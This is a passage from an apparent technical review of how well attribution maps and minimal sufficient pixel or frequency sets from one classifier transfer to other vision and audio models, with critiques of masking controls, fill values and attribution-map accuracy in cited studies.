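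The evidence for families is less clear in the individual scores. Swin-T does better with VGG19's maps than with those of the three other ordinary transformers (0.75 to 0.79), which may be because VGG19's maps are useful to almost any network. Comparing differences between scores gives better evidence that transformers share features. VGG19's maps beat Swin-T's by 0.11 on ResNet50, but by less than 0.01 on DeiT-S, another transformer. If a map's general usefulness and a network's general tolerance simply add up, neither can explain this contrast.

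### Minimal sufficient sets

Jiang and colleagues also examined how much of an image each network needs. They divided each image into 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient sets, which keep at least 90% of the network's confidence in the full image and contain no smaller set that does. They then removed patches from each set and counted the subsets that still kept at least half of the original confidence.

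| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Subsets keeping half the confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

ResNet50's confidence tends to drop abruptly when a patch is missing, rather like that of the AND model in the previous section, although ResNet50 has several alternative sets of patches. Swin-T's confidence drops more gradually, like the averaging model's.

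The type of normalisation seems to matter more for this difference than the choice between convolution and attention. ConvNeXt-T uses convolution and also has thousands of subsets. Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with different components. Giving each a smaller field of view reduced the counts to 3,090 and 4,276. When they also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales all channels of an image together, with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately, the counts fell to 673 and 943. They suggest that batch normalisation lets a few large activations dominate the prediction.

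The averages warrant some caution. A set of eight patches has only 254 smaller, non-empty subsets, so nine such sets have at most about 2,300. Unless the count includes duplicates, most of Swin-T's 7,268 must come from images with much larger sets.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object to defining sufficiency by a confidence threshold, because a set of pixels can pass the threshold even if the network now ranks another class first. This is probably a minor problem with a 90% threshold, but if the threshold is half the original confidence, a network that was 60% confident needs only 30% to pass. They instead searched for small sets of pixels that preserve the top class, using 15 models from five architectures. They acknowledge that a model's confidence on these sets can be very low.

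The average pixel set covered 5% of the image for EVA Giant, a large transformer, and 23% for Inception V4, a CNN. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total size of the two sets. It averaged only 0.14 to 0.30 between the best models of each architecture, partly because the sets differ in size. EVA Giant and Inception V4 scored 0.14. Sets of their average sizes would score about 0.09 if placed randomly, and only 0.38 if all of EVA Giant's pixels were inside Inception V4's. Low overlap does not show that one model would perform poorly on the other's pixels. Showing that requires a cross-test, in which each model is run on the pixels the other relies on.

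### From a vision transformer to EfficientNets

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023), in *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, ran a simpler cross-test. They multiplied each image by a vision transformer's attribution map, which darkens the unimportant pixels, and gave the result to two sizes of EfficientNet, a CNN. They made the maps with Grad-CAM and with Soundness Saliency, which searches for a mask that preserves the prediction when parts of other images fill the rest of the image.

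| Input | Vision transformer | EfficientNet-B6 | EfficientNet-B5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full image | 89.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| Soundness Saliency features | 88.8% | 71.9% | 73.1% |
| Grad-CAM features | 58.6% | 44.2% | 43.5% |

Kadir and colleagues conclude that different architectures learn shared features from the same data. The small drop with Soundness Saliency is consistent with this, but they do not report how much of each image the maps preserved. If the maps left most of each image visible, almost any network would still recognise it.

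The experiment lacks a control in which a random mask hides the same share of each picture. Accuracy under such a mask can vary enormously between networks. Jiang and colleagues cite a test that removed a random half of each ImageNet picture, after which the transformer DeiT-S was still 70% accurate but ResNet50 only 0.1%. A mask that keeps the centre of the picture would be a stricter control, because photographs tend to have their subject there. If EfficientNet-B6 scored 70% with a centre mask, the transformer's map would have added almost nothing. If it scored 20%, the 71.9% would be good evidence that the transformer's map identifies pixels that the CNN can use.

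Insertion scores need the same control. Swin-T scored 0.82 with VGG19's maps. That would be 88% of the way from the baseline to the level of retrained copies if a map of the centre scored 0.50, but only 62% if it scored 0.75.

### Pixels that even a retrained copy cannot use

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, provide both reference levels for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They deleted pixels one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced a ResNet18's confidence, until 5% of the image remained. They then showed the remaining pixels to other networks.

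| Pixels shown | Tested network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| ResNet18's chosen 5% | The same ResNet18 | 94.8% |
| ResNet18's chosen 5% | Retrained ResNet18 | 25.8% |
| ResNet18's chosen 5% | ResNet20 | 29.2% |
| ResNet18's chosen 5% | VGG16 | 27.5% |
| Random 5% | ResNet18 | 10.1% |

The chosen pixels are somewhat useful to other networks, which classify images from them more accurately than from random pixels, where accuracy is at chance. But the retrained copy did no better than the other architectures. Without that copy, an analyst might have blamed the low transfer to VGG16 on its architecture.

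These results look very different from the scores of 0.87 or more that Jiang and colleagues reported for retrained copies. Feature size may be one reason. Each cell of an iGOS++ map covers a block of pixels, while Carter and colleagues selected about 50 separate pixels, which can more easily depend on the quirks of one network.

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the chosen pixels alone. In all six pairs of architectures they tried, the second architecture could classify the corresponding test images well. An architecture can therefore learn to use a pattern that its normally trained networks largely ignore. The pattern may not lie entirely in the pixels' colours, though. The first network chose the pixels, so their positions might also reveal the class.

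### Sound

Kelly and Chockler (2026) applied the same idea to audio in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*. They looked for a minimal set of frequencies in a recording that preserves a model's classification, then gave the result to other models. They tested 13 models on music genres, emotions in speech, and deepfake voices. They call this the first such study in any domain, although there is earlier work on images.

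For music, other models assigned the reduced signals the same genre as the original model about 26% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten genres. Kelly and Chockler argue that the models' labels would match much more often if they relied on real musical cues. The signals did not transfer better between models built on the same pretrained network.

Transfer between models could be highly asymmetric. In one pair of emotion models, the first accepted 79% of the second's signals, but the second accepted only 1.6% of the first's. A single similarity score for the pair would have hidden this difference.

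Kelly and Chockler report much higher transfer for deepfakes, but that task has only two classes, so guessing would give 50%. On recordings from a dataset the models had not trained on, average transfer was between 36% and 55%, which is no clear evidence of shared features.

### Masked images are unlike the training data

A mask can itself mislead a network, as the earlier tests of ResNet-50 with blacked-out patches showed. Low confidence in a cross-test may therefore come from the mask, even if the visible features are useful to the network.

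In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) searched a photograph of an ibex for sets of pixels that were enough for EfficientNet-V2 to classify the image as an ibex. They tried several different values for the hidden pixels. None of the sets they found contained any part of the animal.

The fill also affects the counts of patch subsets. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the blur with zeros, Swin-T's count fell from 7,268 to 1,374, while ResNet50's fell only from 297 to 234. Swin-T's count was still higher, but by a factor of about 6 instead of 24. The asymmetry in cross-testing also remained, with ConvNeXt-T scoring 0.71 on VGG19's maps and VGG19 scoring 0.32 on ConvNeXt-T's.

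One option is again to try several fills. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl et al., 2026) averages insertion and deletion scores over black, grey and blurred backgrounds, but for cross-testing, reporting each fill separately is better. Another option is to fill the gaps with plausible values, as *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) does with a method called ROAD.

Chanchal and colleagues' method, ConvAD, avoids fill values by leaving the image intact and setting to zero the activations inside a CNN that come only from the regions to be hidden. Sufficient sets found this way transferred up to 22% better between three CNNs than sets found with ordinary masks. ConvAD works only for CNNs, where it is a counterpart to dropping tokens from a vision transformer. The two procedures are not identical, so their differences could still affect a comparison between the architectures.

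The size of the visible region also matters when comparing transfer. In their results, an older masking method appeared to transfer unusually well, but its sets were more than three times as large as the next largest, so most of the picture was still visible.

### Features a model can use but normally doesn't

A high insertion score shows that a region is sufficient for a network's prediction, but doesn't show that the network normally relies on it. For example, a robust network may recognise a bird from a region shown alone, even if that region has little influence on its prediction for the full picture.

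This offers another explanation for the asymmetry that Jiang and colleagues found. ConvNeXt may work with whatever part of a picture is visible, and may not use VGG19's features at all when given the full picture. VGG19 may fail without the region it relies on.

Deletion curves can help, because they start with the full picture. If hiding model 1's region quickly lowers model 2's confidence, model 2 was depending on something in it. In the appendix of Jiang and colleagues, the asymmetry almost disappears on this test:

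| Tested network | Deletion score, own maps | Deletion score, the other's maps | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG19 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Each network keeps slightly more confidence when it loses the other's region than when it loses its own, and the difference is nearly the same for both. This makes it less likely that VGG19's features are a subset of ConvNeXt's. Much of the asymmetry in the insertion scores could arise because the networks differ in how well they tolerate incomplete images.

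Deletion can also miss features that a network uses. A network that can use either the bill or the throat stays confident when one is hidden, even if it normally uses both. If model 2 succeeds both with only model 1's region visible and with that region hidden, it has more than one sufficient clue, and neither test shows how much it relies on each when the whole image is visible.

### Errors in the attribution map

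Cross-testing also requires an accurate map for model 1. If the map misses the features model 1 relies on, model 2's response to the highlighted region is weak evidence about whether the two models rely on the same features.

Jiang and colleagues repeated their test with Score-CAM, which weights a network's feature maps by how much each one supports the class. All seven other networks had higher insertion scores with VGG19's Score-CAM maps than with their own. ConvNeXt-T, for example, scored 0.75 with VGG19's maps and 0.63 with its own. ConvNeXt-T is unlikely to rely more on VGG19's features than on its own, so its Score-CAM maps were probably poor.

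The Grad-CAM results of Kadir and colleagues have a similar problem. The vision transformer's own accuracy fell from 89.9% to 58.6% on the features Grad-CAM selected for it, so the CNNs' low scores are weak evidence that the models rely on different features. Grad-CAM also had the worst insertion and deletion scores of the eight existing methods Schinagl and colleagues tested on a vision transformer.

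The analyst should first test model 1 on its own map. With iGOS++, the 13 main networks all scored above 0.9 on their own maps, which makes a low score for another network on the same map more informative. A method that searches directly for sufficient sets includes this check, because it keeps only sets that are sufficient for model 1. Repeating the comparison with a second, unrelated attribution method also helps. Most of the family groupings remained when Score-CAM replaced iGOS++, but LeViT-256, a distilled transformer, no longer resembled the other distilled transformer.
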